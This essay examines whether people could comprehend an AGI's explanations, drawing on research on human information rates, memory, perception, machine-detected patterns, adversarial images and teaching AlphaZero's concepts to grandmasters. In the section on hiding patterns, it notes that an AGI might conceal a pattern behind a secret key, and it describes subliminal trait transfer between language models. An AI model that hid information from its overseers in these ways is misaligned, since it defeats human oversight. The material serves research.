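Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that people act on information at about 10 bits per second, whatever they are doing. An advanced typist copying a manuscript types 120 words per minute, or about 10 characters per second. Because English is predictable, each character carries only about one bit on average, so the typist handles about 10 bits per second. Typing slows sharply when the text is a random string.

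Fingers don't seem to be the main obstacle. In one world record for solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded, the competitor looked at the cube for about 5.5 seconds before putting on the blindfold. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at almost 12 bits per second. Zheng and Meister collected similar figures for many other tasks:

| Task | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 5 |
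| Pressing the right key in a choice-reaction experiment | 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Listening to English | 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30 to 50 |

The last few figures are several times higher than 10 bits per second. Some of the spread comes from differences in method, since the figure for listening assumes one bit per character and the figure for speech comes from a different study. Zheng and Meister aren't troubled by this spread because the gap they are trying to explain is much larger. They estimate that the light-sensitive cone cells in one eye can transmit 1.6 billion bits per second, over a hundred million times as much as a person acts on. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) describes estimates like these as accurate to about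 an order of magnitude.

Zheng and Meister argue that most of the detail we seem to see in each glance is an illusion, which is their answer to the objection that we see far more than 10 bits' worth. Our vision is sharp only near the point we are looking at, and the rest of the scene seems sharp because each part becomes sharp when we look at it. They also doubt that photographic memory exists, since anyone who had it would win every memory competition.

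The objection that has held up best is about movement. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the finding "airtight" for conscious tasks but said that unconscious processes such as walking could have much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). A person crossing rough ground constantly adjusts dozens of muscles without thinking about it. Xie and Alanwar report that Sauerbrei and his colleague Andrew Pruszynski made the same criticism, that the limit fits deliberate thought but not control of the body.

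Part of the disagreement is about what to count. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate includes only distinctions that change the outcome of a task, such as which key a person presses, and not slight differences in how hard they press it. Explaining something is a deliberate activity, so the lower figure seems roughly the right one to use for comprehension.

Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who memorised at the speed of a card champion for 100 years, without sleeping, would take in less than 4 gigabytes. If an AGI's explanation contained one gigabyte of incompressible information, absorbing it at 10 bits per second would take a person 25 years. Someone could look up parts of it as needed, but would never have considered most of it.

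How fast people take in information has little to do with whether they understand shorter explanations. Euclid's proof about primes takes less than a minute to read, but some readers need a week to see why it works, even though they already have all the information. Part of the difficulty may be that people seem to do this kind of thinking one step at a time. Zheng and Meister point out that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, although considering them all at once would give a player a huge advantage.

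### What practice stretches

After looking at a position from a real chess game for five seconds, a master can put nearly all of the pieces back in the right places, while a novice can place only three or four. William Chase and Herbert Simon studied this in 1973 with a master, a good club player and a beginner. When they put the pieces on random squares, the master's advantage disappeared. He had learned so many common arrangements of pieces that he could remember a whole castled king's position as one chunk, but his memory wasn't better in general. Later studies with more players found that masters keep a small advantage on random boards, probably because a few familiar patterns appear by chance.

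Chase also took part in an attempt to increase one person's memory span. A student known as SF heard random digits at one per second and repeated them in order. The next list was one digit longer if he got them all right and one digit shorter if he made a mistake. He started with an ordinary span of 7 digits. Chase and Ericsson (1979) reported that he had reached 38 after about six months and 70 after eighteen, with no sign of levelling off. By the time Ericsson, Chase and Faloon published *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* in 1980, he could recall about 80.

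SF was a good long-distance runner, and he turned groups of digits into running times. He remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. When a group didn't make a plausible time, he used an age or a date. He remembered 893 as the age of a very old man, 89.3, and 1946 as the year after the Second World War ended.

If he could hold seven groups of four digits, this trick alone would have got him to 28 digits, not 80. He also decided in advance how to arrange the groups, first in sets of three or four and then in sets of sets. At recall he could work down from the top, finding each group by its place. When Chase and Ericsson showed him a group from a list and asked for the next one, he took 4.4 seconds if it was in the same set and 10 seconds if it wasn't.

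Two other people helped show which parts of the method mattered. The researchers taught SF's system to another runner, who after 75 hours of practice was ahead of where SF had been at that stage. The other person invented her own code from dates and times, remembering 9365342 as 3:42 p.m. on 3 September 1965. But she never planned how to arrange her groups of digits, and she got stuck at about 18 digits, or four groups.

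SF's underlying capacity hardly changed. He never made a group of more than five digits, and he almost never put more than four groups in a set. When the researchers switched from digits to letters after three months of practice, his span fell back to about six consonants. Chase and Ericsson concluded that practice doesn't increase the reliable capacity of short-term memory, which they put at three or four units. SF had learned a fast way to store digits in long-term memory and find them again.

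In later work, Chase and Ericsson argued that working memory itself grows with skill if we include long-term knowledge that an expert can retrieve quickly enough to use. They drew on studies of an expert in mental calculation and a waiter who was very good at remembering orders. On this view, a physicist could keep much more of a physics explanation in mind than a limit of four items would allow. But an AGI's explanation in an entirely new field might be as hard to keep in mind as consonants were for SF, at least until somebody had spent years learning the field.

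### What paper and notation stretch

Writing things down is a simpler way around a small memory. In a 2015 experiment, Evan Risko and Timothy Dunn read people strings of up to ten digits. People who relied on memory did badly on the longest strings, and those who could write the digits down did much better. Many of them wrote even when the string was short enough to remember. People can store far more on paper than in memory, but they still have to read the digits back a few at a time.

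A good notation also reduces what someone has to hold in mind. The twelve binary digits 110010111001 are too many for most people to remember. If we split them into threes and replace each group with an ordinary digit (000 is 0, 001 is 1, and so on up to 7 for 111), we get 6271. Miller described a psychologist, Sidney Smith, who practised codes like this until he could repeat about 40 binary digits. Smith still couldn't hold more items at once than before, and the code wouldn't have helped him remember a list of names.

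Notation can help people reason as well as remember. Suppose 1 per cent of women in a screening programme have breast cancer, and the test is positive for 80 per cent of women with cancer and 9.6 per cent of women without it. Given these percentages, most people, including many doctors, greatly overestimate the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer. The answer is much easier to see from counts. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of them test positive, as do 95 of the other 990. So 8 of the 103 women with positive results have cancer, or about 8 per cent.

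Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave 60 students problems of this kind in 1995. The students reasoned correctly 16 per cent of the time with percentages and 46 per cent of the time with whole numbers. A 2017 review by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs found lower success rates across many studies, about 4 per cent with percentages and 24 per cent with whole numbers. Whole numbers helped a lot, but about three quarters of people still got the answer wrong. They had fewer multiplications to do, but they still had to see that the 95 false alarms belonged in the calculation.

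### Gaps that people don't notice

Unlike SF, who knew when he had forgotten a digit, people in other experiments have missed something without realizing it. In 1999, Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris asked people to watch a video of two teams passing basketballs and count one team's passes. Partway through, a person in a gorilla suit walked among the players. About half of the viewers didn't notice, and many were astonished when they saw the video again. Psychologists call this failure to notice *inattentional blindness*.

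Even experts can miss something in plain view when they are looking for something else. In 2013, Trafton Drew and colleagues asked 24 radiologists to look for small lumps in lung scans. The last set of scans included a picture of a gorilla about 48 times the size of a typical lump. Twenty radiologists missed it, although most of them had looked straight at it.

Recent work suggests that inattentional blindness is less complete than it seemed. Nartker and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, asked people who said they had noticed nothing to guess where an unexpected object had been or what colour it was. As a group, they guessed better than chance, so some had probably seen a little and were reluctant to admit it.

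People can also overlook gaps in their own understanding. In a 2002 study, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked Yale students to rate from 1 to 7 how well they understood devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. The students then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked and rated themselves again. Their ratings dropped, and dropped further after questions such as how someone could pick the lock. Rozenblit and Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. They found the same pattern for natural phenomena such as tides, but little or no drop when people described the plots of films or procedures such as baking biscuits.

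One likely reason is that people can see a device's parts and mistake this for knowing how the parts work together. Another is that people rarely have to explain how a zip works, whereas they often describe films. Someone who feels they understand an AGI's explanation could therefore test this by explaining it to somebody else.

These gaps are very different from the closed concepts McGinn describes. Viewers see the gorilla as soon as somebody points it out, and a student can learn how a lock works in a few minutes. But the experiments make it easier to believe that a mind could have a permanent gap without noticing, because they show that people don't always realize when they have missed something.

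### Whether paper removes the limit on variables

The academics in Halford's experiment had the graphs in front of them, so they can't have failed simply because they forgot the data. Halford had said years earlier that overloaded people typically have all the knowledge and skills they need, but have to integrate too much information in a single decision (University of Queensland, 1998). He thought people could generally recognise relations between only four variables "in parallel".

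With paper, people can work in steps instead of all at once. A gardener who tests fertiliser, sun, soil, variety and watering, with two options for each, has 32 average yields to compare. She can subtract them in pairs to get 16 numbers, each showing how much the fertiliser added under one set of conditions. Subtracting those in pairs gives 8 numbers, then 4, then 2, then 1, which is the five-way interaction. This takes 31 subtractions, each involving only two numbers.

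So working on paper removes the limit on *calculating* the interaction. But if the answer is half a kilogram, she may have no idea what it means or what would happen in a greenhouse. Suppose she then discovers that sun, soil and watering matter only because they affect how fast the roots absorb nitrogen. This new concept lets her treat three variables as a single chunk, so she can think about the rest without difficulty and make a good guess about the greenhouse.

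Halford and colleagues included this kind of chunking in their theory, along with breaking a task into steps, but they noted that we can't use the relations inside a chunk while we treat it as a single unit. For example, speed combines distance and time into one quantity, so we can easily compare the speeds of two cars. But to see how a longer route affects travel time, we have to separate distance and time again. This is usually manageable, because we can think about the relations inside the chunk and the relations outside it at different times.

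In principle, a patient person with paper can split up any rule about yes-or-no variables like this. But Claude Shannon proved in 1949 that most rules with many variables need an enormous number of steps if each step combines two inputs. A typical rule with 40 variables needs tens of billions. Like an incompressible string, such a rule has no short explanation, so an AGI couldn't find one either.

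The harder case is a rule with a fairly short description whose intermediate steps don't correspond to anything people recognise. An AGI that could relate ten variables at once might see the whole pattern directly, while a person could only work through the pieces. Halford's experiment doesn't show whether that person would eventually learn to see the whole pattern too. SF's training gives some reason for hope, since he turned meaningless digits into chunks he could use almost instantly. But he did it by connecting the digits to running times he already knew, and a person would need to find or invent something equally familiar to connect the pieces of the AGI's pattern to.

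## Patterns that machines detect and people do not

A person can have all the data and still miss the pattern in it. Nobody could find some patterns without a piece of secret information, and an AGI would do no better than a person at finding these. Computers find other patterns easily, and only people miss them. People might still comprehend either kind of pattern if somebody explained it to them.

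### Sequences that look random without a key

We can multiply the primes 23 and 47 to get 1,081, and choose a secret starting number, such as 5. We square it, divide the result by 1,081 and keep the remainder, then repeat these steps with each new remainder. The first eight remainders are 25, 625, 384, 440, 101, 472, 98 and 956. If we write 1 for each odd number and 0 for each even one, we get 11001000.

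Lenore Blum, Manuel Blum and Michael Shub proposed this method in the 1980s. With such small primes, the remainders start to repeat after 110 steps, and anyone who knew the rule could find the starting number by trying every possibility. With secret primes hundreds of digits long, this search would take far longer than the age of the universe.

The output is pseudorandom if no feasible test can distinguish it from coin tosses noticeably better than guessing. Running many tests isn't enough to establish this, because it must also hold for tests nobody has invented yet. But Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that any feasible test that can tell a sequence from coin tosses can be used to predict some bit of the sequence from the bits before it, slightly better than chance. Others proved that anyone who could predict bits of Blum, Blum and Shub's sequences this way could also find the two secret primes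 from their product. So the sequences pass every feasible test, as long as factorising such large numbers is infeasible.

Nobody has proved that factorising large numbers is hard, and in 1994 Peter Shor found a method that would do it efficiently on a big enough quantum computer. Cryptographers can base pseudorandom generators on other problems, but every such generator relies on some unproved assumption. If P were equal to NP, none of them would be secure, because an efficient method could find a starting number that produces a given sequence.

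If the assumption is true, an AGI without the starting number (the key) couldn't find the pattern either. Extra speed would hardly help, since each extra digit in the key multiplies the possibilities by ten. Anyone who learns the key can continue the sequence and explain every bit of it with school arithmetic. An incompressible string, by contrast, has no short explanation. An AGI that had chosen the key itself could produce a sequence whose pattern no mathematician could find, and then quickly explain it to them by revealing the key.

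A sequence that only looks random to people is much easier to produce. In the 1960s, many scientists used a generator called RANDU, which multiplied each number by 65,539 and kept the remainder after dividing by 2³¹. Its output looks patternless in a list, but each number is six times the one before it minus nine times the one before that, plus or minus a multiple of 2³¹. If we take the numbers in threes as the coordinates of points in a cube, all the points lie on 15 parallel planes. Anyone can see the planes by rotating a three-dimensional plot of the points until the planes are edge-on.

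### Adding up faint clues

RANDU's pattern is exact, but patterns in photographs are usually statistical. A computer can detect a statistical pattern by combining many clues that are nearly useless on their own.

A hypothetical set of photographs shows two species of moth, and each photograph is made of 10,000 dots. The brightness of each dot varies randomly from photograph to photograph, with a standard deviation of 10 levels. In species A, half of the dots are on average half a level brighter than usual and the rest are half a level darker. In species B, the differences are reversed. Someone who judged by a single dot would be right 52 per cent of the time. But a program could add up the dots that tend to be brighter in species A and subtract the others. After correcting for the usual brightness, the total would average 5,000 for species A and −5,000 for species B, with a standard deviation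 of only 1,000. The program would misidentify fewer than one in a million photographs.

Nobody could see this difference by looking. People can still understand why the program works, and with enough patience they could check its answer with a calculator. But they wouldn't know why the two species differ in this way, and the program couldn't provide an explanation.

### Reading sex from the retina

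Doctors had no known way to tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks on retinal photographs from 284,335 patients and tested them on two other groups, of 12,026 and 999 patients. In both groups the networks identified sex with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.97. This means that, given a randomly chosen man and a randomly chosen woman, the networks would rate the man's photograph as more likely to be a man's about 97% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

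The networks also estimated age with an average error of 3.3 years in the larger group, compared with 7.1 years from guessing the average age for everyone. They were much worse at identifying smokers, with an AUC of 0.71.

To locate the information, Poplin and colleagues trained other networks that highlighted the areas they used to make their predictions. When predicting sex, these networks mostly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. But they were smaller and less powerful than the networks that made the best predictions, which may have relied on something else. People also can't learn from a highlighted area alone which of its features matter.

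Other networks have done less well. In *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild*, Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021) achieved an AUC of 0.80 on a more varied group of hospital patients. In *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, Korot and colleagues trained a network whose accuracy fell from 86.5 to 78.6 per cent on photographs from elsewhere. Some of what these networks learn may therefore be specific to particular patients or cameras. Some of it may also depend on disease. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* reports that networks could identify sex from eyes damaged by diabetes after training on relatively few photographs, and suggests that such eyes may have signs of sex that healthy ones lack.

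People can measure some of the differences themselves. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* follows an earlier study in which the same researchers combined features that eye doctors already measured, such as the shape of the optic disc and the paths of the arteries. In young adults, these features gave an AUC of 0.78. However, the researchers chose them from existing medical knowledge, so the networks may have used different ones.

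In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues used software to display what their network responded to, and wrote down 14 guesses about how men's and women's retinas differ. Nine held up on 100 new photographs, and five of those held up again on another 400. For example, men's blood vessels had more branches, and the area around the optic disc was darker in men.

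The team then tried to teach these signs to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people who had never worked with retinal photographs. Participants looked at pairs of photographs, one of a man's eye and one of a woman's, and tried to pick the man's. At first neither group did better than chance. Both groups then spent about 15 minutes on a presentation and 50 practice pairs with feedback. Afterwards the ophthalmologists were right 65.9 per cent of the time and the others 66.2 per cent.

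Because an AUC is also the chance of being right about a pair, we can compare these scores with the networks', although the studies used different photographs:

| Who or what judged the photographs | Pairs right (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Networks trained on 1.8 million photographs | 97 |
| Korot's network, trained on about 175,000 | 93 |
| Network tested on varied hospital patients | 80 |
| Features that doctors already measured | 78 |
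| Delavari's network, trained on 3,306 photographs | 66 and 73, on two test sets |
| People after 15 minutes of training | 66 |
| The same people before training | 52 |

Delavari and colleagues say the results are consistent with people having learned everything the team extracted from its network, since the people ended up performing about as well as the network. But the network was weak, so the experiment doesn't show that people could learn whatever lets the best networks reach 97 per cent. Everyone also received both the presentation and the feedback, so we can't tell how much the explanation contributed.

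The ophthalmologists' years of experience gave them no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this with telling the sex of day-old chicks, which professionals take years to master. When Biederman and Shiffrar taught beginners one simple distinguishing feature, the beginners quickly did as well as the professionals, so the hard part had been finding the feature.

Retinas may not have a single feature as useful as that. In the set of 400 photographs, men's retinas averaged 351 vessel branches and women's 335, but the numbers varied so much within each sex that, given one eye from each, guessing that the one with more branches was the man's would be right only about 58 per cent of the time. If the best networks combine hundreds of differences like this, a person could understand every one of them and still be unable to weigh them all by eye. They could write down the measurements and add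 up the evidence on paper, as they could with the moths.

### Reading race from X-rays

Researchers have been less successful at explaining a similar result from X-rays. In *Reading Race* (2021; journal version Gichoya et al., 2022), Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues trained networks on three large collections of chest X-rays to predict patients' self-reported race. The AUCs were between 0.96 and 0.99. For Black patients they stayed at 0.96 or above when the researchers trained a network on one collection and tested it on another. Self-reported race is a social category, and radiologists know of no reliable sign of it in an X-ray.

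The team tested several possible explanations:

- **Build.** Predicting race from body mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55.
- **Disease.** Predicting it from the patients' diagnoses gave at most 0.61.
- **Bone density.** Limiting the brightness of the brightest parts of the image, such as bone, still left AUCs of 0.94 and 0.96 for Black patients.
- **One part of the image.** The team divided each X-ray into nine squares. Removing any one of them left an AUC of at least 0.90, and a network that saw only one of the top three squares still scored 0.87 or 0.88.
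- **Visible shapes.** The researchers filtered out the larger structures until they could no longer tell that the image was an X-ray, and the network still did well.

Scanner settings and technicians' habits might contribute, but the team doubted that they were enough, partly because the networks worked across hospitals. The researchers couldn't identify the features responsible. They acknowledged that many ordinary features might together produce the networks' answers, as with the photographs of moths. So the study shows that one team looked hard for a short description and didn't find one, but not that the networks use alien concepts.

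Banerjee and colleagues were worried that a network might misdiagnose Black patients by relying on race, and that radiologists looking at the same X-rays wouldn't be able to tell. Networks trained only to detect disease also contained information about race. When the researchers added a new final layer to one of them and trained only that layer to predict race, it reached an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients. A hospital could still detect the problem by comparing the network's mistakes with patients' recorded race, even if nobody understood how the network recognised race.

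### The regularities behind adversarial images

An *adversarial image* is one that someone has altered to make a network misclassify it, often so slightly that people see no difference. With the moth program, for example, suppose we change every dot in a photograph by one level of brightness, always in the direction that counts against species A. The total for a typical moth of species A falls from 5,000 to −5,000, so the program classifies it as species B, although the photograph looks the same to us. The pattern is still real, and the program uses it to classify unaltered photographs almost perfectly.

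*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that real networks are often fooled for the same reason. It defines a feature as any function *f* that assigns a number to each image *x*, such as a measure of how furry the animal looks, adjusted so that its average is zero. Let *y* be 1 if the image shows a cat and −1 if it shows a dog. The feature is *useful* if *y* × *f*(*x*) is positive on average, which means high values tend to go with cats and low values with dogs. It is *robust* if that average stays positive after an adversary makes the most damaging small change allowed to each image. The total in the moth program is useful but not robust.

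To test whether networks rely on useful features that aren't robust, the researchers did the following:

1. They took an ordinary photograph, such as one of a dog.
2. They altered it very slightly, so that a trained network classified it as a cat.
3. They labelled the altered photograph "cat".
4. They did this for a whole collection of photographs and trained a new network on the results.
5. They tested the new network on ordinary photographs.

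The labels in the new collection look wrong to a person, but the network trained on them classified ordinary photographs with good accuracy. In one version of the experiment, the wrong labels followed a fixed rule, such as labeling every dog a cat. A network that learned from the visible features would have called ordinary dogs cats. This network must have learned from the tiny alterations instead, and they could only have helped if they matched something in ordinary photographs.

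This would also explain why an image altered to fool one network often fools others, since networks trained on similar photographs tend to learn the same features. The researchers call these features "incomprehensible to humans", but the experiment only shows that people can't see them. We can fully comprehend a pattern without being able to see it, as we do with the one in the moths.

Later researchers have questioned how alien the features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them respond to small parts of things that people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) challenges the claim that they are useful. It argues that if they were as useful as ordinary features, networks should be able to learn good general-purpose descriptions of images from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are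 Not Created Equal* (2026) separates images that exploit real features of the data from "adversarial bugs", which exploit a flaw in one network. Ilyas and colleagues had already accepted that some adversarial images are bugs of this kind. When people cannot see what a network is responding to, the reason is therefore not always a limit of human perception, because the data may contain no real feature to see.

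### What people can see in the same images

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, ran eight experiments with 1,800 people to test whether humans can make sense of adversarial images, which many researchers had assumed they could not. In the first, participants saw 48 strange patterns that a network had classified as familiar objects, and guessed which of two labels the network had chosen for each. They were right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

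Participants in the first experiment might have been matching colours, for example by choosing "bagel" over "pinwheel" for a golden blob. The second experiment therefore asked them to choose between the network's first and second choices, which for that blob were "bagel" and "pretzel". People found this harder, but 91 per cent of them still agreed with the network more often than not. In another experiment, people did better than chance even with images that looked like television static, and they improved as they went along.

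*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, a reply by Dujmović and colleagues, argues that the agreement was weak and varied greatly between people and images. In its experiments, agreement fell almost to chance when the researchers controlled which images and labels people saw. They concluded that people had mostly been making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. Even if the original result holds, it is more about whether people can predict a machine's labels than whether they understand them.

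Most of these images also had visible patterns, unlike the barely altered photographs that Ilyas and colleagues studied. Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could read the faintest alterations, some of which are too small to change what a monitor displays. They thought the eye's resolution might be the obstacle in such cases, rather than the concepts people use to recognise objects.

Faint alterations do affect people slightly. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) reports that people who saw each image only for a moment made more mistakes with altered images than with the originals. They also made more mistakes than with copies that had the same alterations added upside down, so the alterations did more than make the images less clear.

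*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments in which people could look at images for as long as they liked. In one experiment, participants saw two nearly identical copies of a photograph that showed neither a cat nor a truck. The researchers had altered one copy to make neural networks more likely to classify it as a cat, and the other to make them more likely to classify it as a truck. When asked which copy looked more like a cat, participants chose the one altered towards "cat" a few percentage points more often than chance. This bias appeared consistently across hundreds of participants, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 levels on a scale from 0 to 255.

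The human visual system responds to some of the regularities that networks use, but so weakly that people rarely notice. Similarly, the people who said they hadn't seen an unexpected object still guessed its colour better than chance. But responding to a regularity isn't the same as comprehending it. A participant who slightly prefers one copy doesn't know what is cat-like about it, and would need a computer to find out which dots had changed.

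### Hiding by accident and on purpose

When a pattern is hidden by accident, like the signs of a patient's sex in the retina, researchers can collect more data, change one thing at a time and compare the results, as Delavari's team did. They may fail, but nobody is working against them. Someone who hides a pattern on purpose can choose one that nobody can feasibly find without the key. So when people find no pattern in an AGI's output, they should be much less confident that none exists if the AGI might have a reason to hide one. Adversarial images involve both accident and intention, because somebody designs the alteration but the pattern it exploits was already in the photographs.

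In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger case of accidental hiding. They told a language model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with cats, then had it continue lists of numbers that contained no reference to cats. When they trained a second model, the student, on these numbers, it sometimes named cats as its favourite animal. They called this transfer *subliminal learning*. It generally occurred when the teacher and student had started as the same model, but not when they had started as different ones.

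Sharing a starting point therefore works a little like having the key to a pseudorandom sequence, although nobody chose it for that purpose and no theorem rules out other observers finding the trace. Cloud and colleagues also gave an explanation people can follow. As the student learns to imitate the teacher's numbers, training pushes its internal settings towards the teacher's. Because the two models started out the same, this can also change how the student behaves on unrelated subjects. Someone can understand this explanation and still be unable to find anything related to cats in the numbers.

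It isn't clear how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that researchers have found the effect in several models from OpenAI and in smaller ones from other developers. But it attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of training that saves computing resources by adjusting a small set of added numbers instead of the whole model. The paper investigates only models that anyone can download, because OpenAI doesn't disclose the details of how it trains models for customers.

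## Experiments in teaching people what a model has learned

Delavari and colleagues taught people, in about 15 minutes, to tell a person's sex from a retina roughly as well as a weak network could. A harder test is to try to teach the best people at a task the methods of a model that outperforms them. Board games are good for this because programs have beaten the top players for years, and it is fairly easy to tell when a player has improved.

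AlphaZero taught itself chess, Go and shogi without training on games played by people. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could still detect many human chess concepts in its network. It might also have concepts that people lack, which people may or may not be able to learn.

### Looking for new concepts in AlphaZero

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find such concepts and teach them to four grandmasters. AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning in a given position, with a search that plays out possible continuations and chooses between them. Each layer of the network turns the position into a list of numbers, and one of the layers the researchers studied produces 16,384 of them.

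They represented a concept as a *direction*, a list of weights, one for each number in a layer. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

Suppose a layer produced only three numbers. After a move that AlphaZero chooses they are 2, 5 and 1, and after a move that it rejects they are 2, 3 and 4. The weights 0, 1 and 0 give the first position a score of 5 and the second a score of 3, so this direction might represent something that AlphaZero's play tends to increase. The researchers compared whole sequences of moves in this way, without having to name a concept beforehand. They looked for weights that scored AlphaZero's chosen sequence at least as high as the rejected ones at every step, while keeping the total size of the weights as small as possible, which tends to make most of them zero. For plans that avoid something,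 such as losing a piece, they reversed the comparison.

An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), describes tests of the method on concepts people already have. The directions put new pairs of positions in the right order at least 95 per cent of the time for simple concepts, such as whether a position contains a rook, but only about 75 per cent of the time for the measures that Stockfish, another chess program, uses to evaluate positions.

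Many of the directions represented something players already knew, or worked for only one position. The researchers tried to avoid this by searching only positions where AlphaZero and a slightly weaker version of it chose different moves, and then applying two filters.

The first filter tested whether another network could learn the concept. The student was a much earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 per cent of the positions that illustrated the concept. The researchers trained it to imitate the final version on some of those positions and tested it on others. With the concepts they kept, the student improved much more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

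The second filter was novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games through the network. They kept a direction only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in the human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining directions, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

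A concept that passes the second filter is rare in human games, but people may already know it. A grandmaster might understand a slow, complicated plan but avoid it because simpler plans are safer against human opponents.

### Teaching four grandmasters

In the earlier version, Schut and colleagues thank the four players: Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion; Dommaraju Gukesh, who won the title in 2024; Hou Yifan, a former women's world champion; and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts, and no two players had the same ones.

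The players first had two hours to solve four puzzles per concept. They then spent an hour studying AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles. The solutions listed the moves AlphaZero would play and the replies it considered, without explanation in words. Finally, the players had two hours to solve new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player's notes gave a wrong reason for it.

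| Player | Correct before | Correct after | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 6 |

The last row contains a small error, since 7 of 15 would be a rise of 9 points. The earlier version gives this player's scores as 38 and 44 per cent, which fits 7 of 16. Either way, the four players together went from solving a quarter of the puzzles to solving nearly half.

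They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error (a measure of how far the average could be off by chance) of 0.12, which looks too small. Because scores changed by whole puzzles, these results can't give a standard error across concepts below about 0.3. The improvement probably wasn't just luck, but the evidence for it is weaker than the published figure suggests.

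One puzzle illustrates what the players learned. A grandmaster wanted to move a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it to a different square, which tempted Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the defences around Black's king. In one continuation, White could then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. The same sacrifice would have lost if the pawn had not advanced.

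After seeing AlphaZero's moves, the grandmaster explained in their own words why it was clever to provoke the pawn. They had solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four new ones after it. Someone who can explain why a plan works and find similar plans in new positions has comprehended something, even in the strict sense.

It is less clear whether the grandmaster comprehended AlphaZero's *concept*. Schut and colleagues admit that they can't easily say what the puzzles for this concept have in common. The grandmaster may have understood each plan without grasping what connects them in the network.

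The teaching seems to have failed for another concept, which involved giving up material for more space on the board. One player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed it in a new puzzle afterwards, because they thought the opponent could hold on to the extra material. The researchers suggest that players may need more examples of this concept or that it may be inherently difficult.

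The study's biggest weakness is that it had no human comparison group. The researchers checked that the student network learned more from well-chosen positions than from random ones, but they didn't make the same comparison with people. After an hour with AlphaZero's solutions, the grandmasters may simply have become more willing to consider strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think such experienced players would be less prone to it than others.

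Scoring players against AlphaZero's move can also understate what they learned. Some players mentioned the move in their notes but chose a different one, which counted as a failure even if they had understood the idea. AlphaZero can also rely on far more calculation than a person can manage, so a player might fully understand a plan but reject it because they couldn't check that it was safe.

The study also can't show whether AlphaZero has concepts that nobody could learn, because the first filter was designed to remove them. That filter rejected 97.6 per cent of the candidates, but some of those may be teachable to people. The paper attributes the figure to the rule for choosing the student, and the student was a version of AlphaZero, so a concept that was hard for it might be easy for a person. The grandmasters never saw any of the rejected concepts, although those would be the most informative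 about human limits.

### Go players after AlphaGo

Go players have taken part in a much bigger, unplanned experiment. In 2016 AlphaGo, a predecessor of AlphaZero, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would play its most famous move. A stronger version beat the world number one, Ke Jie, the following year. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes him as saying afterwards that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go".

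Similar programs became available to the public in 2017, and players began to study with them. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) used one to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The moves became significantly better after the programs appeared. Players also made more moves that nobody had played before, and these became associated with better play.

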